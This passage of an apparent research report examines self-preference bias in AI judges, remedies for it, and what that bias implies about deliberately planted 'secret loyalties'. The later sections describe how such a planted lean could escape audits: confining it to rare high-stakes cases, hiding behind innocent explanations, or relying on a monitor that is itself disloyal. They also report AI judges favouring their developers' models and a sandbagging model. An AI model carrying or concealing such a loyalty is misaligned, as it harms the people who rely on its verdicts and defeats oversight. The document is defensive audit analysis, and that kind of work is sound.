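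The method assumes that a judge can assess each criterion independently. If Alder's style makes a reply seem clearer, more logical and more accurate, the judge will make the same mistake on three of the five criteria, and Alder will still win. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that judges also deviate from their rubrics, so the stated criteria don't fully explain their overall verdicts. Having a program count the five choices would stop a judge from overruling them, but the bias could still affect each choice.

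### Retraining a judge or adjusting its activations

Anyone with access to a model's internals can change the judge itself. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three gold judges from other developers decided by majority which summary was better. Llama's vote counted as biased when it chose its own summary and the gold judges preferred the other.

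One remedy was to retrain Llama with direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to favor good responses over bad ones. Another was steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations as it reads and responds. The simplest vector comes from a subtraction:

steering vector = average activations for unbiased verdicts − average activations for biased verdicts

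Adding this vector should push the model toward unbiased verdicts. Barzdukas and colleagues also made an optimized vector by searching for the numbers that best turned biased votes into unbiased ones. The table shows the results for retraining and for the vectors built without telling Llama which summary was its own.

| Remedy | Biased votes corrected | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed | Correct votes for itself reversed |
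|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 49% | 8% | 11% |
| Steering, averaged vector | 97% | 23% | 87% |
| Steering, optimized vector | 97% | 50% | 47% |

Steering corrected almost every biased vote but also reversed many correct ones. With the averaged vector, Llama mostly voted against its own summary, even when that summary was better. With the optimized vector, it reversed about half of its correct votes, as many as random voting would. Retraining corrected fewer biased votes but reversed far fewer correct ones.

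A prompt reminding Llama about self-preference corrected none of the biased votes. According to the paper, it also reversed 88% to 100% of the correct votes, which would mean Llama then chose the worse summary in almost all of those cases. Those figures may instead be the share of correct votes that stayed the same.

Some of the "biased" votes were probably ordinary mistakes. Two of the researchers, Roytburg and Bozoukov, later worked on the study that subtracted votes for other models' wrong answers, which reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.76% on one set of math problems. A remedy could therefore correct many votes by making a judge more accurate, without making it less partial to its own work. Roytburg and colleagues argue that a better measure of bias would also provide better examples for building steering vectors.

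The experiment involved one small judge, one opponent and one task. It also depends on the gold judges being right, because any preference they share would end up in the retrained model or the steering vector.

### Panels and effective votes

A panel dilutes a bias that only one judge has. If one of nine judges gives Alder an extra 0.9 points, the panel's average rises by only 0.1 points, but if all nine do, it rises by 0.9. Majority voting reduced the bias in the hiring study, but a panel helps less the more often its members make the same mistakes.

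In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine AI judges from seven developers were correlated. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, where 0 would mean that one judge's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 would mean that both always fail on the same questions.

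The formula that reduced Hossain and colleagues' ten judges to about 3.5 independent ones also gives the number of effective votes in Kohli's panel. To derive it, suppose each judge's error has variance v and the correlation between any two judges is φ. The variance of the average error of k judges is:

v × [1 + (k − 1) × φ] / k

For n independent judges, it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives:

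n = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

For Kohli's panel:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. The first five alone provided 1.96 effective votes. With the same average correlation, no number of judges could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

The nine judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced about 0.04 such questions. Even when the panel was unanimous, its answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

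Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks. The last column gives the panel's estimated accuracy if the judges' errors had been related only because some questions were harder for all of them.

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship between sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relationship between sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
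| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two AI answers (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every task, but a retailer without the correct answers wouldn't know which judge was best. The average judge was right only about 67.5% of the time on the first task, so the panel was better than a judge chosen at random.

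Choosing judges from different developers didn't make their errors independent. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.603, higher than the 0.437 between two OpenAI models. A panel with the best judge from each developer was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Giving more weight to accurate judges barely helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

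Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous questions, on which a judge could reasonably disagree with most people. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. The study measured accuracy rather than self-preference, so a panel may dilute individual favoritism more than these numbers suggest.

A different voting rule can help if judges are known to err in the same direction. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a research center at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judges that recognized valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. Majority voting reduced the worst-case error from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. The stricter rule works because the judges are too lenient but a few usually object. It might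 not help if every judge favored Alder, since it depends on some judges objecting.

### Adjusting judges toward a consensus

Instead of counting votes, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, adjust each judge's results to bring them closer to those of the other judges. UDA stands for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, and "unsupervised" means that it needs no human labels. It starts from Elo ratings, which rise or fall after each comparison:

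new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K determines how much one comparison can change a rating. If Alder and Birch have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so with K = 32 a win over Birch adds 16 points to Alder's rating.

UDA replaces the fixed K and the result with values from a small neural network. The network compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same question, because a judge may favor answers that resemble its own. If an Alder judge picks an Alder reply that closely resembles its own, UDA might reduce K to 20 and count the win as 0.6. Alder would gain only 20 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 2 points. The network is trained to produce ratings close to the average of all the judges' original ratings.

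Zhang and colleagues tested ten judges on 100 new questions. Before the adjustment, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. Afterward, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

This result partly follows from the method, because UDA trains the network to reduce differences between judges and then measures the bias by those same differences. The comparison with human ratings is better evidence. The average correlation between the judges' ratings and people's rose from 0.65 to 0.81, so on these questions the consensus brought most judges closer to human opinion.

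UDA uses the consensus among judges as a proxy for the truth, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this could reinforce a bias that most judges share. Suppose five judges overrate Alder by 50 points and five underrate it by 50. Their average is correct, so moving every judge to it removes the bias. But if nine judges overrate Alder by 50 points and the tenth is fair, the average is 45 points too high. Moving every judge to that average leaves the total error at 450 points, and the only fair judge now overrates Alder by 45.

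### Correcting the average with human labels

To correct a bias that all the judges share, the retailer needs human ratings, but its staff don't have to rate every comparison. They can rate a random sample, which shows how far the judge is off on average:

corrected result = judge's result on everything − (judge's result on the sample − human result on the sample)

If the judge gives Alder a 60% win rate overall, but in the sample the judge gives it 61% and the staff give it 54%, the corrected win rate is 60 − (61 − 54) = 53%.

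How far this reduces the number of human ratings needed depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With a very large number of AI verdicts and the best possible weighting, the share of human ratings still needed for the same precision is 1 − ρ², a standard statistical result. Halving the number of human ratings therefore requires a correlation of about 0.71.

Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This is a serious limitation for developers testing their newest models, because they may not have a more capable judge. If the same limit applied to the retailer, the 38,000 votes needed to detect a half-point change in Alder's win rate would fall to 19,000 at best.

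The correction also applies only to the average. The retailer would have a better estimate of how often Alder should win, but it wouldn't know which verdicts were wrong and might still send customers the worse reply. The method assumes that the sample is representative and the human ratings are fair. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, an earlier guide from Google, warns that a judge developed with one expert's labels will inherit that expert's biases. It recommends 30 good labels from an expert over 300 from non-experts. But a win rate based on 30 comparisons has a margin of error of about 18 points, so 30 labels would reveal only a very large bias.

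### Google's advice on auditing judges

Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes a three-part method that Google recommended in October 2026. The first part tests stability by running the same judge several times on the same output and measuring how much the scores vary. Large variation may mean that the scoring instructions are ambiguous. A stable judge can still be biased, as Claude Opus 5.5 was in Han and Kim's study.

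Google also recommends comparing judges with human experts, using measures such as Cohen's kappa that correct for chance agreement. AICET's figures show why the correction matters. Suppose 90% of the feedback is valid, and a judge accepts 96% of the valid feedback and rejects 25% of the invalid feedback. It agrees with the experts 89% of the time (0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25). But because it accepts about 94% of all feedback, it would agree with them 85% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore only about 0.25, from (0.889 − 0.851)/(1 − 0.851).

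The third part is to use several judges. Each can score one criterion, which should keep polished writing from raising the score for accuracy. Google also suggests running at least two different models on the same output and comparing their scores, which could reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. Kohli's results are a reason to be cautious here, so comparing the models with human experts is still necessary even when the models agree with each other.

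### The remedies compared

The studies used different measures of bias, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Measured effect | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding names | Ansari and colleagues: bias of 1.24 places without names, 1.15 with them | The judge reacts to names rather than to the text |
| Yes-or-no rubrics | Pombal and colleagues: 8 of 12 judges still favored their own code | Precise criteria leave no room for bias |
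| Telling the judge to ignore authorship | Xu and colleagues: GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 to 61 points, Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30 | The judge can follow the instruction |
| Rewording answers | *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*: synonyms reduced the bias, but paraphrasing the competitor's answer increased harmful self-preference | The bias comes from style, and rewording preserves quality |
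| Choosing a stronger judge | Yang and colleagues: 6 of 13 capable judges favored themselves by more than 8 points | Ability brings fairness |
| Scoring criteria separately | Yang and colleagues: average reduction of 31.5% in four models | The judge can keep the criteria separate |
| Retraining | Barzdukas and colleagues: corrected 49% of biased votes and reversed 8–11% of correct ones | The training labels are fair |
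| Steering activations | Barzdukas and colleagues: corrected up to 97% of biased votes but reversed many correct ones | The model represents bias separately from good judgment |
| Majority voting | Kohli: nine judges provided 2.18 effective votes | The judges make different mistakes |
| Adjusting toward a consensus | Zhang and colleagues: self-ratings narrowed from between −21% and +56% to between −15% and +4% | The judges' average is close to the truth |
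| Correcting with human labels | Dorner and colleagues: a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates saves at most half of the labels | The sample is representative and the raters are fair |

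## What the unplanted biases show about deliberate favoritism

Researchers tested these remedies only on accidental favoritism. Published views differ on how hard deliberate loyalties would be to counter. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that go undetected in audits based only on the models' responses. Banerjee's post *Secretly loyal AIs* calls the problem "very tractable", and Banerjee expects the main bottleneck to be getting people to adopt existing countermeasures.

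Neither work is mainly about judges, so the four arguments below are inferences from the studies of accidental bias, except where they cite a published view.

### Years of work on a bias that nobody hid

Zheng and colleagues suspected self-preference in 2023. More than two years later, in January 2026, Roytburg and colleagues showed that most of the effect earlier methods had measured also appeared when judges assessed other models' wrong answers.

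The bias took two and a half years to measure even though nobody was hiding it, so one that someone was working to hide might take longer. Chen and colleagues, who used questions with answer keys, say the bias was hard to separate from quality because earlier studies had relied mainly on subjective tasks. According to *Play Favorites*, earlier studies often mistook real differences in quality for bias, or wrongly assumed that AI judges and people use a rating scale in the same way. In August 2026, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* still described the causes as contested.

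But an auditor today could use existing methods: crossed panels, matched wrong answers and regressions against human ratings. At least some of their results are repeatable. When Awuni and colleagues repeated the judging on a third of their prompts, with smaller judges and different software, the average lift was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 6.7 originally.

The delay is also a poor guide to how soon people would notice a loyalty. Zheng and colleagues saw a gap as soon as they compared judges with human voters, and researchers then spent years working out how much of such gaps was bias. A deliberate loyalty can also leave evidence that an accident can't, such as instructions, training examples and colleagues who know about it. Anthropic's auditors uncovered an aim that other staff had hidden in a model, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* called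 the auditors' techniques a critical advance for AI safety.

However, the new methods work best when the auditor already suspects a particular beneficiary. With self-preference, the possible beneficiary is the judge itself. With a planted loyalty, even knowing the beneficiary may not be enough, since Lamerton and Roger found that the detection rate stayed low. The long delay is therefore weak evidence about a judge with an obvious possible beneficiary, but stronger when there is no obvious candidate.

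### Favoritism that outsiders can measure

Han and Kim work at a business school and used the same commercial access to the judges that any customer can buy. Using public votes and about $157, they found that GPT-6 Luna favored Anthropic's models, although Anthropic didn't make Luna. They also estimated how much each judge favored its own developer, with a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points. If someone had trained a judge to favor one developer in most comparisons, a similar study would probably reveal it.

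*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found a bias toward models from the judge's own provider in a much smaller test. It examined whether models give overconfident answers when a medical question leaves out important information. Judges had about 42% higher odds of giving a lenient verdict to a model from their own provider. Of the 24 ways to match four judges with four providers, the true matching produced the strongest effect. That gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest this test can produce. Excluding each model's own-provider judge also changed the apparent order of the models.

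These studies compared the judges with an independent reference, either human votes or judges from other companies. Without such a comparison, the retailer would see only that Alder wins often, which would also happen if Alder wrote the best replies.

The auditor also has to group the verdicts in the right way. Han and Kim couldn't tell a systematic lean from random mistakes using the rankings alone for any of the judges, because random disagreement with the voters at the same rate could have produced a ranking equally far from the voters' own. The leans appeared only when they grouped the results by developer. If a judge favored replies that recommend Alder's shopping app, whoever wrote them, grouping by developer might not reveal the bias.

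Broad favoritism is easy to measure, so people who have independent judges or human ratings could probably find it. This gives much less reason to expect them to find favoritism that affects few comparisons.

### How many comparisons an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a lean of 6.7 percentage points toward Alder, the average lift in Awuni and colleagues' panel. Each comparison scores 1 if Alder wins and 0 if it loses, and a fair judge would choose Alder half the time. The standard deviation of the scores is then 0.5. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of flagging a fair judge and wants a 90% chance of catching a biased one:

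n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.5² / 0.067² ≈ 585 comparisons

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 1.28 from the 90% chance of detection. Ansari and colleagues planned their study with the same two standards and calculated that about 114 observations would be enough to detect a win rate of 65% instead of 50%. The formula above gives a similar number, 117, for that win rate.

Now suppose the judge has the same 6.7-point lean in only 1% of comparisons, such as those that decide large contracts, and is fair in the rest. Its average lean is 0.067 points. The formula squares the lean, so one that is 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as many comparisons:

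n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.5² / 0.00067² ≈ 5.8 million comparisons

If the auditor samples the contract cases directly, 585 are enough. If it can recognize them but cannot select them in advance, it must draw about 58,500 random comparisons to obtain 585. That is still one hundredth of 5.8 million, because the auditor can analyze the contract cases separately instead of averaging them with the others.

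At Han and Kim's prices, judging 585 comparisons in both orders would cost less than $4, while judging 5.8 million would cost more than $30,000. Neither amount includes the cost of human ratings.

An auditor who doesn't know which cases matter can test several kinds of case. With 20 kinds and a 5% threshold for each, the auditor should expect one false alarm even from a fair judge. Dividing the threshold by 20 prevents most false alarms but raises the number of comparisons needed to about 1,030 for each kind. That is about 20,600 in total, still far below 5.8 million.

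These figures assume that the auditor knows how often a fair judge would choose Alder. If the auditor has to estimate that from another judge's verdicts on a separate set of comparisons, it needs about 1,170 comparisons for each judge. A stronger bias takes fewer comparisons to detect. If the judge chose Alder in 80% of evenly matched contract cases, about 30 would probably be enough.

Auditors should therefore test high-stakes cases separately instead of relying on a random sample. The retailer could start with verdicts that decide contracts or direct customers to a particular company's services, and an AI developer with verdicts that influence whether it releases a model. Favoritism in these cases would be most valuable to whoever planted it, and accidental bias would do the most harm.

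### An innocent explanation for almost any lean

If the audit finds that an Alder judge favors Alder, the company can truthfully reply that many judges favor their developers' models and that nobody seems to have planned it. This reply becomes more believable as researchers learn more about accidental favoritism.

Comparing the judge with Alder's other models is one way to test what causes its lean. If the cause is training data or a writing style that Alder's models share, Alder's other judges should lean by a similar amount. A judge that leans much further than the others would need another explanation.

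Sibling models can differ greatly without anyone having planned it. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 favored Anthropic by 0.173 and 0.129, while Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned against it by 0.136. The gap between Opus and Haiku is more than four times the 6.7-point lean in the audit example. If we treat these three leans as a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a fourth Anthropic judge runs from −0.78 to +0.89, a range that would include almost any result.

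The comparison also depends on whether the judges rank answers or score them. Ansari and colleagues' two OpenAI judges both ranked their own answers too high, but when scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol was generous to its own answers and GPT-5.6 Terra was harsh on its own. Terra's scoring bias also changed with conversation length. In simulated consultations, it underrated its own work by 0.36 points after two turns and overrated it by 0.08 after eight.

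Haiku 4.5 showed opposite biases in two studies. With model names hidden, it rated Anthropic's models lower than voters did, but according to *Section 4b*, it rated transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. An auditor comparing Haiku with other Claude models could therefore conclude that it favors Anthropic or that it is biased against Anthropic, depending on the test.

Similar biases across sibling models wouldn't rule out deliberate favoritism in Alder's case either. If someone had corrupted training data that all the models share, they might all show the same favoritism.

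Comparing the same judge before and after a stage of training would be more informative because it would show when the bias appeared, but usually only the developer has both versions. An outsider could instead change only which company a reply helps and see whether the verdict changes. Familiar phrasing couldn't explain a large change, although the company's reputation might. This test can rule out some innocent explanations, but it can't show what anyone intended.

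The retailer may not need to know whether an unfair verdict was an accident or ordered by an executive, because the verdict harms it equally either way. Intent matters more to a court, a regulator or a customer deciding whether to trust Alder again.

### Judges that people keep using

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges and, according to Ansari and colleagues, found that OpenAI's models were the most popular judges for medical benchmarks. In Ansari and colleagues' own later panel, the two OpenAI judges had the largest rank bias. A benchmark that used only one of them would tend to favor that model's answers, and readers might not realize that the judge was the cause.

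The earlier studies came out before Ansari and colleagues published their result, so they couldn't have taken it into account. But researchers had been discussing self-preference since 2023, and the use of AI judges kept growing. In October 2026, Google warned that judges may give higher scores to related models. Lagonsin reports that Google recommended auditing the judges rather than abandoning them.

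Continuing to use a biased judge can be reasonable. The healthcare review found moderate to strong agreement between AI judges and experts in many settings, though reliability varied considerably, and it recommends using judges to complement experts. A judge that favors Alder may also be suitable for choosing between two Birch replies. The popularity of AI judges therefore shows only that a known bias often isn't enough to make people stop using a judge, not that they ignore the bias.

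A company that tolerates an accidental bias in an AI judge might cancel its contract if it learned that the supplier had introduced the bias deliberately. But that is hard to prove, because the same bias could have arisen by accident. Without proof, people may treat deliberate favoritism as one more known flaw.

The bias could also grow if no one corrects it. Feng, in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, warns that the training feedback loop can amplify self-preference. If each Alder judge selects the training examples for the next, every new judge may add its own bias to the one it inherits. A planted loyalty could grow in the same way, even after the person who planted it had left the company.

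### Which findings carry over

How much accidental bias shows about deliberate favoritism depends on which aspect we compare: what a judge favors, how often, what triggers the favoritism, who benefits, or whether anyone hides it.

Findings about what a judge favors transfer least to deliberate favoritism, because loyalty to Alder's business needn't depend on writing style. The scandal study by Finke and Casper is more relevant because it measured favoritism toward a company's interests. Garg's experiment with trained characters also suggests that training can change a judge's verdicts in ways that a self-preference test would largely miss.

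A commenter on *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* objects that "loyalty" is hard to apply to language models because they lack the continuity that people have. A judge may indeed have no memory of earlier comparisons. But evaluator loyalty requires only that training has made the judge's verdicts consistently serve someone, so the objection is more about the word "loyalty" than about the danger.

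Findings about average bias apply to deliberate favoritism if a planted bias is as widespread as an accidental one. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in every medical specialty they analyzed, from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. The differences between specialties were no larger than chance could explain, so almost any sample of questions would have revealed the bias. A planted bias might not be as widespread, so an audit needs separate samples of the cases that matter.

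The methods for finding triggers are more useful than the triggers themselves, because an auditor can vary the beneficiary much as researchers varied the labels. But according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, some loyalties could depend on a model's continuous assessment of its situation, and testing one feature at a time would reveal less about those.

Looking inside the model may not show whether its favoritism is deliberate. The *Research Agenda* notes that ordinary knowledge of an organization may be hard to distinguish from loyalty to it, and a judge needs to know about Alder to judge replies about Alder's shopping app.

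Evidence about who benefits from unplanted biases is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that whoever benefits from a bias planted it. An accidental bias can help a competitor, as Luna's did, so a Birch judge that favors Alder isn't proof that Alder corrupted it.

Studies of self-preference offer almost no evidence about concealment, because nobody had tried to hide the bias. The blind audits are more informative, and their results were mixed even when the auditors knew that every model contained a hidden behavior. The *Research Agenda* adds that models can sometimes detect when someone is evaluating them. This may be less of a problem for judges than for chatbots, because an auditor can mix test comparisons with real ones in the same format.

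### Remedies for an intended lean

A remedy is more likely to work on a planted loyalty if it doesn't depend on why the judge is biased. The table applies this reasoning to checks by a program and to remedies that researchers have tested only on accidental bias. The last column assumes that Alder supplies every available judge.

| Remedy | Would it work on an intended lean? | Who could apply it if Alder supplied every judge? |
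|---|---|---|
| Hiding names | Only if the lean depends on the names and the text doesn't reveal who benefits | The retailer |
| Rewording answers | Probably not, if the new version still recommends the same company | The retailer |
| Choosing a stronger judge | There is no particular reason to expect it | The retailer, but only from Alder's models |
| Scoring criteria separately | Partly, if the lean affects only some criteria | The retailer |
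| Checking answers with a program | Yes, for anything the program can decide without the judge | The retailer |
| Retraining the judge | Possibly, if fair examples cover the affected cases | Alder, or anyone else if Alder releases the model |
| Panels and consensus | Yes, if most of the judges are unaffected | Nobody could be confident of an independent panel |
| Correcting with human ratings | Yes, on average, for the kinds of cases the raters sample | The retailer |

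Retraining might remove a loyalty that nobody has found, just as it worked on the sandbagging model that Taylor and colleagues' auditors had missed. But that model was hiding an ability, and retraining may affect a loyalty differently. A retrained judge could also become fair on ordinary comparisons but stay biased in cases the new examples left out. High-stakes cases therefore need separate tests before and after retraining.

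Human ratings can also help build a better judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how people and AI judges compare responses that contain advertising. A small Qwen model trained on human preferences was more accurate than a majority vote of judges without that training. Five of the study's eight judges, each from a different developer, agreed more with one another than with the other three. Such a group could dominate a vote without providing five independent opinions.

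A panel of judges can itself be a source of favoritism. Awuni and colleagues warn that someone could use information about judges' biases to assemble a panel that favors one model family. Nobody would have to train a disloyal judge, so anyone who relies on a panel's verdict should ask who chose the judges. Awuni and colleagues recommend balancing the panel across families and reporting how the results change with its membership.

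### If one company supplied every judge

Relying on a single supplier would remove the most convenient ways to detect and correct a bias. If Alder supplied every judge, the retailer could compare Alder's models only with one another, so it could easily miss a loyalty they all shared.

The same risk exists when different companies build judges from one original model. The retailer might buy judges from three companies and still depend on one developer's training. Garg points out that the best monitor for a model may be one built from the same original, because models seem to have privileged access to their own behavior. But such a monitor may also share the model's values and blind spots.

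Alder would have the best tools for finding and removing a loyalty. But if its executives had ordered the favoritism, outsiders would have to investigate, and Alder might refuse them the access they needed. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee lists such barriers among the reasons a loyalty can be hard to uncover.

Monitoring by another Alder model would offer limited protection. According to the *Research Agenda*, robust monitoring can restrict a disloyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, but the monitor itself could be disloyal. A regulator could require Alder to give independent auditors access to its training records, although the auditors would still need to know what to look for.

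The retailer should also keep its judge's old verdicts. Han and Kim published every verdict from their study because companies may retire the models involved, and no one could then repeat the experiment exactly. If Alder withdrew a judge after a complaint, the retailer's records might be the only evidence left of how that judge behaved.

Programs could still check refund amounts and deadlines, and the retailer's staff could still rate the replies. Staff ratings would vary too, so the 585 comparisons in the audit example might not be enough. If the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the staff's ratings were 0.3, the retailer would need about 820 comparisons to detect the same lean. At two minutes each, these would take about 27 hours, as long as the staff rate the high-stakes cases and not a random sample.
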